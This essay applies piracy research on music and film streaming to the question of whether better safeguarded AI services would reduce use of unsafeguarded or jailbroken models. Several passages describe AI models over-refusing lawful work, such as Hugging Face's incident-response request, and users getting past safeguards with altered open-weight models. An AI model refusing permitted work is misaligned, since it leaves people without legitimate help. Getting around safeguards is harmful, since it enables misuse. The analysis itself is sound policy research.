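# Can Easy Access to Safeguarded AI Reduce Demand for Models Without Safeguards?

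## What is the proposal, and why compare AI with piracy?

Companies that offer AI chatbots and coding assistants use training, filters and monitoring to make them refuse or block harmful requests, such as help with a fraud or a computer attack. People can get around these safeguards by downloading a model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses, or by coaxing a commercial chatbot into an answer it should have withheld. Lawmakers and companies can respond with prohibition, by restricting the downloads and punishing the misuse. They can also compete, by making the safeguarded service so cheap, capable and easy to use that few people bother with anything else.

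The case for competing with models without safeguards comes from music and film, where legal streaming often gets the credit for reducing piracy more than lawsuits and site blocks did. On this account, most people who pirated had no particular wish to break the law, but legal services were late, expensive, incomplete or awkward to use. Closing a pirate site fixed none of these problems, so people moved to another until a good legal service removed their reason to pirate. Applied to AI, the argument is that most people who turn to a model without safeguards want something lawful that safeguarded services overprice or refuse by mistake, and that a service that gave it to them would win them back.

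*Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues, 2010), a study of television piracy, opens with two remarks from 2003 about whether media companies can compete with piracy. James Gianopulos, co-chairman of Twentieth Century Fox, said, "We can't compete with free." Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, took the opposite view: "You'll never stop [piracy]. What you have to do is compete with it."

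Gabe Newell, co-founder of the game company Valve, went further than Jobs. "Piracy is not a pricing issue. It's a service issue," he told a conference panel in Seattle in 2011, according to a transcript in GeekWire. He had made the same argument on Australian television in 2009, according to GamesRadar. He explained his reasoning most clearly in an interview reported by Handrahan in *Valve*. He said a pirate supplies the game anywhere in the world, at any hour, to a computer at home, while the legal seller locks it to a region, releases it three months after the American launch and sells it only in shops. The pirate therefore offers a better product, regardless of price. Newell cited Russia as evidence. People had told him it was a waste of time, but it became Valve's second-largest market in continental Europe, after Germany.

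Those revenue figures, which come from the seller, show that many Russians would pay for games, but not how many of the buyers had pirated before. Valve's own pricing test is also hard to reconcile with the slogan's claim about price. When the company quietly varied the price of one game, revenue stayed constant, so more people must have bought it when the price was lower.

In AI, people often make the argument in reverse, complaining that refusals drive users away. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models, was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff gave records of the attack to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team used a downloadable Chinese model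 on its own machines instead. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, concluded that such limits only make American models less competitive. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and his company's disclosure is more cautious than he was, saying that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial services.

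*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates what users want from a model that may refuse them, using data from LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Commercial models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. This is close to Newell's point, with refusals in place of region locks. The paper also estimates that a rule making every model refuse alike could shift users towards the commercial ones.

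### Open weights, jailbreaks and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. "Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight" because its formal definition also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account.

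Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but others can later remove those refusals. An unsafeguarded model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses, or that its developer released without safeguards. A jailbroken model still has its safeguards, but a user has got it to answer requests it should refuse. A company can watch for jailbreaks on its own service, fix the weakness and ban the account, but nobody can do this for a model on a stranger's computer. A victim may be unable to tell which kind of model an attacker used, as happened to Hugging Face.

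Safeguarded access means using a model through a service whose provider keeps the safeguards in place and can monitor and ban users. Its most visible part is refusals, which *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines as responses in which a system declines a request to maintain safety and ethical standards. Over-refusal is the refusal of a lawful and harmless request, such as a security team's request for help reading its own attack logs. Some providers try to reduce over-refusal through verified access, which loosens the safeguards for users whose identity or profession the provider has checked.

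A dissatisfied user who leaves the commercial services for a downloadable model gives up some quality, though on most measures less than a year's worth of progress. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model matched the level the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and that the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They also reported that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined office tasks.

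### What each choice costs the user

In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2017) use a small model of competition between legal and illegal supply. A viewer has time for L films and can get them in three ways. The viewer can rent or buy single films at a price p each, from a catalogue so large that it always includes the film they most want. A subscription has an access fee A, after which films are free, but its catalogue is limited, so the viewer often settles for a second choice, at a misfit cost m per film. Piracy has a fixed cost F, the trouble of learning to use file-sharing software such as BitTorrent, and a marginal cost c per film, which covers poorer copies, guilt and the risk of a lawsuit.

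If the viewer rents x films, watches y by subscription and pirates z, the viewer chooses the mix that maximises

V(x + y + z) − px − my − cz, where x + y + z = L.

V is the enjoyment of watching. Since the total is always L, V is the same for every mix and only the costs differ. The viewer therefore takes everything from the source with the lowest marginal cost (p, m or c). The fees A and F do not affect this choice because they do not change with one more film. They affect the earlier decision of whether to subscribe or learn piracy at all.

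Take a viewer who watches ten films a month, with invented prices:

| Source | Cost before the first film | Cost per film | Cost of ten films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | none | p = $4 | $40 |
| Subscription | A = $10 a month | m = $1 | $20 |
| Piracy | F = $20, once | c = $0.50 | $25 in the first month, then $5 |

An experienced pirate has already paid the learning cost F, so they compare $5 a month for piracy with $20 for the subscription and keep pirating. If the subscription becomes free, its monthly cost falls to $10, all of it misfit, and they still keep pirating because m is larger than c. They would switch if the free service's misfit fell below 50 cents a film or the cost of piracy rose above a dollar a film. Newcomers are easier to keep away from piracy. With the subscription free, piracy would save them $5 a month and take four months to repay the $20 cost of learning, so many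 would never start.

The damage is also hard to undo because learning to pirate is a one-time effort. Danaher and colleagues reason that when a legal source disappears, some customers will learn to pirate and, because further downloads take almost no effort, will download more than they ever bought. They will still know how to pirate when the legal source returns.

The same scheme applies to requests to an AI system, with refusals as the misfit. Suppose a user makes 100 requests a month to a free safeguarded service, which answers 95 well and refuses five, each worth $2 to the user. The alternative is an unsafeguarded model at home, which takes $50 worth of time to set up and gives slower, weaker answers, a loss of 30 cents per request. Because the user can choose separately for each request, a user who already has the home model will keep the service for the 95 and use the home model for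 the five, where losing 30 cents is better than losing $2. The film model's logic would instead have the service win every request, since its misfit averages only 10 cents over all 100. The service gets 95% of the use but none of the requests it refuses, and it can't improve on that by cutting its price, which is already zero.

The same example also shows where the proposal is most plausible. Switching saves this user $1.70 on each refused request, or $8.50 a month, which recovers the $50 cost of setting up a home model in about six months. If four of the five refusals were over-refusals and the provider corrects them, the saving drops to $1.70 a month and recovering the $50 takes more than two years. A user who has not yet set up a home model probably never will. Reducing over-refusals can thus keep people from acquiring the means to get answers to requests that were rightly refused. This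 effect may be weaker for jailbreaks, which may need far less preparation than a home model. It also won't deter someone who values the one remaining answer at $500, since they will still pay the $50.

Some refused users give up rather than go elsewhere. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the first step, whether a refusal makes users stop sending messages. Because a language model's answers vary at random, the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one, so the difference in what users do next is plausibly an effect of the refusal. He applied this comparison to 15 models in two large collections of real conversations. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and for the rest he found no clear effect. In one case the estimate pointed the other way, which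 he attributed to persistent users who tried the refused request again. Conversation logs don't record whether the users who stopped went to another model or gave up.

Hugging Face's case shows another drawback of hosted services, one that the film model doesn't include. By running the analysis on its own machines, the company also kept the attacker's data and its own stolen credentials in-house. For users who care about that, reducing refusals would not remove the drawback.

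### How to tell whether a better offer changed anything

Piracy rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after the launch of a legal service is weak evidence that the service caused it. Researchers want to measure displacement, the fall in use of one source caused by use of another. One of the two main methods in the piracy studies is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. In December 2007, the American network NBC's programmes left Apple's iTunes store while those of ABC, CBS and Fox stayed. Danaher and colleagues compared piracy in the two weeks before and after the removal. They assumed that piracy of NBC's programmes would otherwise have changed as much as piracy of the other three networks' programmes did, and attributed the excess, a rise of 11.4%, to the removal. The method depends on that assumption.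 If people who learned to pirate to get NBC's programmes then pirated the other networks' programmes too, the comparison group was also affected and the estimate is too low.

A randomised trial needs no such assumption, because the offer is assigned at random. Godinho de Matos and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company that gave a random half of 10,225 households a free package of film and series channels for 45 days. With groups that large, the two halves should differ only in the gift. Only 65% of the households that received it ever watched the channels for more than 90 minutes at a stretch, and 19% of the others also did, because they had subscribed on their own. The trial therefore measures the effect of making the offer, which is smaller than the effect of taking it up. On average, the gift did not change the likelihood that a household used BitTorrent. The company identified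 pirates from logs that mostly detect heavy users, so the result may not carry over to casual ones.

### Users and harm

Both studies measure the amount of piracy, which comes close to measuring the harm to a film studio, since each download costs it about the same. With AI, the number of people who use unsafeguarded or jailbroken models can change without a matching change in the harm they do. Imagine 1,000 users of unsafeguarded models, of whom 980 want lawful things, such as violent fiction or the analysis of malicious code, and 20 run frauds. If a better service with safeguards attracts 900 of the 980, the number of users falls by 90% but the number of frauds stays the same. If the 20 switched instead, the number of users would fall by only 2%, but a provider able to monitor and ban them would have a chance to stop the frauds.

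## Did legal streaming draw listeners away from music piracy?

Music piracy fell in several countries as legal streaming spread. In Norway, illegal song sharing fell by more than 80% between 2008 and 2012, according to *Going with the stream*, a review by the economics consultancy Oxera. In Britain, the share of people who had downloaded music illegally fell only from 31% in 2012 to 26% in 2015, but the number of tracks downloaded illegally fell by nearly 40% between 2013 and 2015. Many British pirates seem to have continued but downloaded less. In the same years, courts were ordering internet providers to block pirate sites and smartphones were changing how people listened, so these falls don't show how much streaming contributed.

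### How many streams replaced one pirated track

Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, tried to isolate the effect of streaming by comparing 21 countries, mostly European, where Spotify grew at different speeds. Spotify offers a large catalogue of songs on demand, either free with advertisements or, at the time, for $10 a month. It did not publish total streams, but from April 2013 it published weekly figures for the 50 most-streamed songs in each country. Aguiar and Waldfogel added these up to measure Spotify use. From Spotify's 2014 payments to rights holders, they calculated that total streams were about 11.2 times the top-50 figure.

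For piracy, they had weekly counts of BitTorrent downloads of 8,000 popular artists in the same countries. These counts ended in December 2013, which left about eight months of overlap with the Spotify data. For each country c and week t, they estimated

piracy(c, t) = country(c) + week(t) + α × streams(c, t) + error(c, t).

The country term accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as population. Anything that affected all the countries at once, such as Christmas, is captured by the week term. The coefficient α measures whether piracy fell more where streaming grew faster. The estimate is −0.238, so each extra stream of a top-50 song was associated with 0.238 fewer pirated tracks. Since each top-50 stream stands for 11.2 streams in total, a single stream displaced about 0.021 pirated tracks (0.238 ÷ 11.2), or one for every 47 streams. Someone who downloads a track may play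 it dozens of times, so this effect is larger than it sounds.

The paper's abstract gives a different number, 137, which is how many streams displaced one sale of a digital track. Set beside the 47, it suggests that streaming replaced piracy about three times as readily as it replaced sales. But the 137 comes from American data that run to March 2015. For the same countries and months, the two rates were almost equal:

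| What the streams displaced | Countries and period | Streams per track displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated tracks | 21 countries, April–December 2013 | 47 |
| Track sales | 21 countries, April–December 2013 | 49 |
| Track sales | United States, April–December 2013 | 29 |
| Track sales | United States, April 2013–March 2015 | 137 |

The estimated effect of streaming on American music sales shrank almost fivefold once the data covered more of Spotify's growth. Aguiar and Waldfogel did not have a longer series for piracy, so their estimate of one fewer pirated track for every 47 streams might also have shrunk with more data. In the American data alone, the effect on piracy was no longer distinguishable from zero once they allowed for a steady trend over time. The evidence that streaming reduced piracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

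The comparison also cannot rule out the influence of other changes that followed the same pattern across countries as Spotify's growth. If smartphone use grew fastest where Spotify use did, the estimate for Spotify includes some of the effect of smartphones. Older measures, such as the French and Swedish anti-piracy laws of 2009, matter less because the country term accounts for any effect that had settled by 2013. A site block that began during 2013 could still distort the result. The data also cover only BitTorrent, so people who switched to another kind of piracy would look as if they had stopped.

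### Why piracy and streaming can rise together

Aguiar and Waldfogel found the opposite pattern for individual artists. In weeks when people in a country streamed an artist more, they also pirated that artist more, by about one track for every 47 extra streams. (The match with the earlier 47 is a coincidence.) The pattern persisted after they adjusted for each artist's weekly popularity across all the countries. Sales of individual songs also rose with streaming.

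Local popularity probably explains much of this. If a singer appears on Swedish television, Swedes will both stream and pirate her songs that week, even if neither activity causes the other. Country totals are less affected, since a country's overall interest in music changes slowly, while Spotify was growing mainly because it was new.

Even a real effect on one song may not hold for music as a whole. Pandora, an American internet radio service, switched off songs in randomly chosen areas and found that they sold 2% less there, so playing a song helped sell it. Some of those sales may have come at the expense of other songs. Aguiar and Waldfogel take this caution from the economist Stan Liebowitz, who studied the arrival of radio in America in the 1920s. Total record sales collapsed as radio spread, and Liebowitz blamed radio, even though stations are widely thought to help sell the songs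 they play. The proposal for AI also depends on total use, so the country-level estimates are the better evidence.

*Displacement and complementarity in the recorded music industry*, by Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues, used price changes in the French market between 2014 and 2017, rather than country totals, to address the popularity problem. It found that streaming displaced digital sales of individual tracks but promoted sales for artists as a whole. It did not study piracy.

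### The dispute with Billboard

The public argument over the Spotify study was about money. Aguiar and Waldfogel concluded that streaming was roughly revenue-neutral for the music industry because income from streams offset lost sales. Glenn Peoples of the trade magazine Billboard objected that their own figures showed a gain. At 0.7 cents each, the 137 streams that displace one sale bring in about 96 cents, while the lost sale costs rights holders 82 cents. David Touve of the University of Virginia also argued that a gain of about 15 cents was hardly neutral, The Music Network reported.

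Waldfogel replied on the blog Digitopoly that both figures in this calculation were uncertain. His 95% confidence interval ran from 118 to 164 streams per lost sale. Depending on what Spotify paid, rights holders needed between 98 and 137 streams to make up for a lost sale. The ranges overlap, so the data were consistent with either a small gain or none. He agreed that separate figures for free and paying listeners would have been desirable. Without them, nobody can tell whether the free service or the subscription drew people away from piracy.

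The journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), covers several streaming services together. Aguiar and Waldfogel could not separate the services' effects, but they again found that streaming displaced piracy and that revenue roughly balanced. The services paid a lower average of 0.21 cents a stream, so about 384 streams earned as much as one sale. For revenue to balance, it must therefore have taken far more streams to displace one sale than the original estimate of 137.

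### Music and film in the Netherlands

Poort and Weda (2015), in *Elvis Is Returning to the Building*, counted people who pirated, whereas Aguiar and Waldfogel had counted tracks. They used one survey of Dutch consumers from 2008 and two from 2012, each with between 1,500 and about 2,000 respondents. Between 2008 and 2012, the share of the population that had downloaded music from an illegal source in the past year fell from 34.8% to 21.7%. For films and series, the share rose from 11.2% to 18.3%.

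Poort and Weda used this contrast between music and film piracy to test other explanations. Tougher enforcement should have reduced both kinds of piracy, and faster broadband could explain the rise for film but not the fall for music. The average music album became 4% cheaper and the average DVD 2% cheaper, so prices did not diverge much either. But the legal supply did differ. People who had pirated music rated the choice of titles on paid legal services 3.96 out of 5, almost the same as illegal sources at 3.95. People who had pirated films or series rated legal services 3.67 and illegal sources 3.89.

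Respondents ranked the range of titles and the price as the two most important factors in choosing a source. Those who thought legal downloads and streams were expensive also pirated more, which seems to conflict with Newell's claim that piracy is not a pricing issue.

Film is an imperfect comparison, however. Smartphones are better suited to playing songs than two-hour films, so they could have moved listeners to legal services without doing the same for film viewers. Broadband may also have increased film piracy while something other than streaming reduced music piracy.

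Later Dutch figures are consistent with this explanation but add little evidence for it. NL Times' *Piracy in Netherlands continues to decline as legal alternatives take over* (2017) reports a survey in which the share of people downloading music and films from torrent sites fell from 41% in November 2013 to 27% in January 2017. Telecompaper, the research firm that ran the survey, attributed the decline partly to services such as Spotify and Netflix. Poort and Weda put illegal downloading of all kinds at only 27% in 2012, so the two surveys must have measured different things and do not form a single trend.

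### When a free service became worse

A French study found that free streaming slightly increased piracy. In June 2011, the streaming service Deezer limited how much its free users could listen. If free streaming had been keeping them from piracy, the limit should have led some to pirate again. Aguiar (2015), in *Let the Music Play?*, tested this with a difference-in-differences analysis of 5,000 French internet users' browsing records. The limit reduced free users' visits to unlicensed download sites by up to 2% and to licensed ones by up to 2.9%. The journal version, *Let the music play?* (2017), estimates both effects at around 2% and suggests that free streaming had encouraged downloading most among lighter listeners.

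Aguiar's explanation is that people discovered songs on the free service but could not easily take them along on a phone or music player, so some downloaded them, legally or illegally. The effect was small, and the study measured visits to sites rather than downloads. Listeners who reached the limit could also turn to other free services, so the study does not show what would have happened without any free streaming. It does show that a free service can attract many users and still leave them a reason to pirate.

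Studies of this kind have found much smaller effects than the fall in Norway might suggest. *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020) reviewed the peer-reviewed research on music, film and other media for the US Patent and Trademark Office, and concluded that better legal supply reduces piracy but that no such strategy had been shown to reduce it by more than 25%. Other causes may account for much of the larger national declines. Streaming may also reduce piracy gradually, as young listeners grow up without learning to pirate, and studies of a few weeks or months would miss this effect. Even with streaming available, pirate music sites still attract visitors.

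### Why music suited the remedy

Music services made the misfit in Godinho de Matos and colleagues' cost model unusually small. Poort and Weda describe several competing services that each offered a complete, up-to-date catalogue, typically for €5 to €10 a month, so a listener needed only one. Film companies, by contrast, released titles in stages, and pirates often had a film long before any legal online service did.

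The free tier also removed the access fee. In early 2015, three-quarters of Spotify's 60 million users paid nothing. They could choose any song on a computer but could only shuffle songs on a phone, a limitation similar to the one that Aguiar thought sent Deezer's users to download sites. Poort and Weda cite a theoretical paper by Halmenschlager and Waelbroeck, which concludes that a free tier can reduce piracy without stricter enforcement if its restrictions are limited.

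Record companies rarely withheld songs from streaming, although a few artists kept new albums off it at first to sell more copies. Aguiar and Waldfogel suggest that all the labels together might earn more by holding out for higher payments, but a single label that holds out loses listeners to its rivals. Merlin, which represents independent labels, even accepted lower royalties from Pandora in return for having its artists recommended more often. Piracy also limited what the labels could demand. Aguiar and Waldfogel note that if the labels had forced Spotify to charge $25 a month, its users might have gone back to pirating.

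A music service could license nearly every song that pirates offered, but a safeguarded AI service cannot offer everything that a model without safeguards does, because it must keep refusing some requests.

Listeners who moved to streaming also made piracy slightly worse for those who stayed. Users of file-sharing networks supply one another with files, so, as Oxera points out, downloads become slower and the selection smaller as people leave. Open-weight models don't have this weakness, because a downloaded model works just as well however many other people stop using it.

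## Did easier legal access reduce film and television piracy?

In three cases, researchers estimated that people pirated a film or television title roughly 10% to 20% less when they could also get it from a legal online service. In each case, a network or studio put its titles on a service, or took them off, on a single day while its competitors changed nothing. This makes the effect of legal access easier to isolate than it is for Spotify, which spread over several years while smartphones and site blocks were also changing piracy. But when a telecommunications company gave free film and series channels to households that already pirated, those households were just as likely to keep pirating.

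### NBC leaves iTunes and returns

Apple charged one price for nearly every television episode on iTunes, and NBC wanted to vary its prices. NBC reportedly supplied 40% of the store's video. When talks broke down in August 2007, it announced that it would leave. Apple refused to sell NBC's new season and removed the older seasons on 1 December. People could still buy those on DVD.

Danaher and colleagues measured piracy by recording daily downloads from Mininova, then the most popular site for finding BitTorrent files. In the two weeks after the removal, average daily downloads per episode rose from 237 to 265 for NBC and fell from 405 to 397 for the other networks. The 11.4% rise is their estimate after adjusting for lasting differences between episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4% to 19.4%. They found no such rise in the same weeks of 2008. Entire seasons of *Saved by the Bell*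 and *Xena: Warrior Princess*, which nobody had been sharing on Mininova before, also appeared there within two weeks of leaving iTunes.

The 11.4% rise amounts to about 48,000 extra downloads a day, while NBC had been selling only about 23,000 episodes a day on iTunes. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the one-time effort of starting to pirate, which may include overcoming scruples as well as learning BitTorrent. Customers who had made that effort could then download more episodes than they used to buy. If the main deterrent applied to every download, as the fear of a lawsuit does, former customers should have pirated fewer episodes than they had bought.

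They also considered whether former iTunes customers had made downloads faster by sharing files, which attracted other people. The effect would have been largest for obscure programmes, because a few extra users make a large difference when hardly anyone is sharing a file. But piracy of popular and obscure episodes rose by similar percentages.

The rise in piracy is more certain than the finding that it exceeded the lost iTunes sales. The confidence interval for the extra downloads runs from 13,500 to 77,400 a day, so they may not have exceeded the 23,000 lost sales. Danaher and colleagues also inflated the comparison by counting each download of a whole season as one download of every episode. Someone who wanted one episode but downloaded a file of 22 added 22 downloads, while an iTunes customer would have bought only the one. The 48,000 extra downloads could therefore have come from fewer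 people than the 23,000 sales did.

NBC's DVDs did not benefit, although they contained the same programmes that viewers had been downloading. Their sales ranks on Amazon changed no more than those of the other networks' DVDs. Viewers used to downloading apparently did not see DVDs as a substitute, at least in the first two weeks.

NBC's programmes returned to iTunes in September 2008. If former customers had kept pirating, piracy of NBC's programmes should have fallen by less than it had risen. It fell by 7.7% relative to piracy of the other networks' programmes, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Danaher and colleagues regard this as consistent with a lasting shift to piracy and warn media companies that pirates may be hard to win back.

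The estimate is too imprecise to support a strong warning. Its standard error implies a range from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 11%, which includes a complete reversal of the original increase. The new television season started at the same time and caused large daily swings in the piracy of older episodes. NBC had also helped launch Hulu, a free streaming site, in March 2008, so some of its viewers already had another legal source when its programmes returned to iTunes. In the 2007 data, piracy of NBC's programmes stayed higher on most of the 25 days after their removal, but it is unknown whether it would have stayed higher if they had returned promptly.

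### Adding television to Hulu and older films to iTunes

The opposite change came in July 2009, when ABC joined Hulu, which streamed television free with advertisements of 15 to 30 seconds. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age*, compared nine ABC series that joined the site with 62 series, from ABC and four other networks, whose availability did not change. Hulu carried only the latest five episodes of each series, so they counted piracy of only those episodes.

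Average downloads fell by 41% for the nine series and by 23% for the others between the four weeks before ABC joined Hulu and the four weeks after. Some decline was normal because the season had ended and interest was fading. After adjusting for differences between episodes, the study estimated that joining Hulu reduced piracy by about 18%. Estimates over shorter periods were slightly smaller, and the study summarises the effect as a fall of 15% to 20%.

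With only nine series, chance could have produced a difference of this size. The 18% estimate has a p-value of 0.13, so a gap at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if Hulu had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and even the estimates for shorter periods are only below 0.10. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues nevertheless called the drop statistically significant.

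Two other findings make an effect more plausible. The same comparison for the summer of 2008, when ABC was not on Hulu, showed a gap of only 2%, so the decline was probably not seasonal. Piracy of the other networks' series also dipped when ABC joined, possibly because ABC's viewers discovered some of those series on Hulu. If so, ABC's arrival reduced piracy in the comparison group too, and the 18% figure underestimates the effect.

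The evidence on older films covers many more titles. Smith, Telang and Zhang (2019), in *I Want You Back*, used a major film studio's data on 1,520 of its back-catalogue films that were added to iTunes between April 2011 and April 2012. They estimated that availability on iTunes reduced monthly piracy of the films by 11.8%. A slide in *Streaming, Sharing, Stealing* (Smith, 2016), a talk to a film-industry audience, gives a lower figure of 6.5%. The slide cites a 2015 paper by Smith and others, probably an earlier version of the same research. If so, the estimate nearly doubled between versions, and its exact size deserves little weight.

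The films that people pirated most before their iTunes release also sold the most copies there, although people did not rent them more. Popular films attract both pirates and buyers, so this does not show that pirates became buyers. A studio could still use piracy figures to decide which old films to put on sale first.

Both cases suggest that even for people who know how to pirate, each further download has some drawback, such as effort, lower quality or guilt. Otherwise, none of them would switch to a legal copy. Some of the drop in downloads may instead come from newcomers who watched legally and never learned to pirate. Either way, more than 80% of the piracy of these titles continued, even when the legal version was free.

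### A free gift to households that already pirated

The randomised trial by Godinho de Matos and colleagues followed households, so it could show whether anyone stopped pirating, which download counts cannot. An outside firm that monitors BitTorrent had detected all the households sharing files in April or May 2014. In mid-December, a random half of them received ten channels free for 45 days. Eight channels showed films and two showed series, including *House of Cards* and *Fargo* a few days after their American premieres. Viewers could watch anything from the previous week whenever they liked, so the package worked much like a streaming service. It normally cost $13 a month.

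Households that received the gift watched 4.6% more television than the others, or roughly 12 extra minutes a day. They also uploaded 4.5% less data and downloaded 4.2% less. For an average household in the trial, the fall in downloads was about 150 megabytes a day, or a third of a television episode. It is weak evidence of less piracy because downloads cover all internet use, including web browsing and legal video, and BitTorrent accounted for only a fifth of the download traffic that the company could identify on its network. The fall in uploads is better evidence, since BitTorrent accounted for 68% of the upload traffic that the company could identify.

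The share of households that used BitTorrent at all during the 45 days was half a percentage point lower among those with the gift, with a margin of error from a fall of about two points to a rise of one. The share that watched the channels was 46 points higher, at 65% compared with 19%. For every 100 households offered the gift, about 46 took up the channels because of it, nearly all of them in addition to BitTorrent, and at most about two stopped using BitTorrent.

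Across both groups in the trial, about 40% of households used only piracy, 29% combined piracy with the subscription channels and 10% used only the channels. Most of the rest used none of these sources, and a few rented films. These figures are estimates from a model of households' choices, not direct counts, but they agree with the main result that most people who watched the channels continued to pirate.

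### Would a better catalogue have changed the result?

Perhaps the channels didn't show the films that households wanted to watch. To test this, Godinho de Matos and colleagues used the households' BitTorrent records from June to November 2014 to build a recommendation system. It listed the 50, 100 or 150 films that each household would probably most like to watch. A household's fit is the share of its list that was available on the free channels. With lists of 150 films, the average fit was 10%, or 15 films.

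They then estimated how the effect of the gift varied with fit. For the lists of 150 films, the result is

change in the chance of using BitTorrent = 0.8 − 18.2 × fit,

where the change is in percentage points and fit runs from 0 (none of the films) to 1 (all of them). The 0.8 is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Fit with the free channels | Predicted change in the chance of using BitTorrent |
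|---|---|
| None | +0.8 points |
| 10%, the average | −1.0 point |
| 54%, the highest in the trial | −9.0 points |
| 100%, which no household had | −17.4 points |

The last row corresponds to the paper's main result, reported as an 18% fall in the likelihood of using BitTorrent among households whose preferences matched the channels perfectly. The fall is actually about 18 percentage points. About three-quarters of the households used BitTorrent during the trial, so a fall of that size would mean that nearly a quarter of those users stopped. More than half of all households would still pirate even if every film on their list were available free.

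This prediction extends a straight line far beyond most of the data. With lists of 150 films, no household had a fit above 54%. With lists of 50, the fit reached 100%, but the average was 12%, so households near the top must have been rare. Nobody knows whether doubling a fit of 50% would double the effect. The last few missing films might hardly matter, or they might matter most because they keep a household using BitTorrent.

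The company chose at random which households received the channels, but how well the channels matched a household's tastes was not random. Households with a good match may have been readier to give up piracy for other reasons, such as caring less about new releases. If so, improving the catalogue for other households might reduce piracy less than the equation predicts.

A further analysis used machine learning to sort households by how strongly they seemed to respond. The 20% of households with the strongest predicted response had a higher average fit than the rest, which agrees with the equation. But within that group, households that received the gift had been 22 percentage points less likely to use BitTorrent before it arrived than those that did not receive it. Random assignment should leave no such gap, so the sorting seems to have picked out chance differences as well as real responses.

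The gift also reduced BitTorrent use less when households had to wait for the recommended films, although the evidence for this is weak. Among households whose recommended films were available on the first day, the gift reduced the chance of using BitTorrent by an estimated 3.2 percentage points. Each day of waiting reduced this effect by about 0.1 percentage point, and the average wait was six days. Both estimates are significant only at the 10% level.

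Even a much larger service would have had difficulty offering the films each household wanted. Godinho de Matos and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 5,600 titles, the size of Netflix's in the United States in 2016, excluding films released in cinemas in the previous 15 months. They excluded these because the industry releases films in stages, and subscription services receive them late. On average, this catalogue contained half of the 15 films most strongly recommended to each household. Most pirates tended to want newer films.

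### What the households would have paid

The trial also provided an estimate of how much a better-matched service would be worth to these households. Some households faced a price of $13 for the channels and others a price of zero, so the effect of price on their choices could be estimated. In the model, a perfect fit reduced the appeal of piracy by 1.081 units, and each dollar added to an option's price reduced that option's appeal by 0.166 units. A perfect fit was therefore worth 1.081 ÷ 0.166, or about $6.50 a month. The estimated value of a Netflix-sized catalogue, which had a 50% fit, was half that, or $3.25 a month, when Netflix cost $8 to $9 a month in the United States.

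The $3.25 figure is an average, although the paper's abstract describes it as the most that households in the sample would pay. Some would have paid more, as the households that subscribed without the gift did. The estimate is also fragile, because the effect of fit behind it is significant only at the 10% level, and the calculation combines an effect measured with lists of 150 films and a 50% fit measured with lists of 15. The researchers would have preferred to offer the service at several random prices, but the company could not do this for business reasons.

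### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The two kinds of study measured different outcomes. Suppose a household pirates 90 films and episodes in 45 days, about the average rate in the trial, and nine of them are on the free channels. If it watches one of the nine legally instead, its piracy of titles on the channels falls by 11%, about as much as in the iTunes studies, and its total piracy falls by about 1%. If it watches all nine legally, its piracy of those titles ends and its total piracy falls by 10%. In both cases, it still counts as a BitTorrent household.

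Godinho de Matos and colleagues looked for this pattern by checking whether anyone in each group had pirated each title on the channels. They report that the gift reduced this probability by 3.6 percentage points, from a starting level of 39%. This is weak evidence that the gift displaced piracy of the titles it included, although it seems to agree with the natural experiments. The households without the gift started at 35% and stayed there, so the two groups were almost level during the gift. The estimated reduction comes from the first group having pirated more of these titles beforehand, which must have happened by chance in the random assignment, and a chance gap tends to close by itself.

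The studies also covered different people. Anyone who used Mininova could affect the download counts, including former iTunes customers pirating for the first time. The trial covered mostly heavy BitTorrent users, who had already made the initial effort needed to pirate. Occasional or would-be pirates might respond to a much smaller improvement in legal access. This explanation is consistent with the results but untested, because neither kind of study observed such people separately.

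The trial was also short. Households knew that the channels would disappear at the end of January, so they had little reason to give up piracy when they would need it again in February. A permanent service might change more habits, or households might subscribe to it and keep pirating.

The same distinction between use and users applies to people who keep an unsafeguarded AI model for requests that a safeguarded service refuses. If a better service took over some of those requests, these people would send fewer requests to unsafeguarded models, but a survey of who uses such models would still count them.

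### What the researchers concluded, and who paid

Before the trial, Smith and Telang wrote in *Why Digital Media Require a Strategic Rethink* that "consumers will behave" if legal content became easier to get and piracy riskier. After the trial, Godinho de Matos and colleagues, including Smith, were more doubtful about legal access by itself. They concluded that this approach would require much earlier releases and much lower prices, which would probably reduce the industry's revenue while curbing only a small share of piracy. They argued that companies would first need to make piracy more costly or inconvenient.

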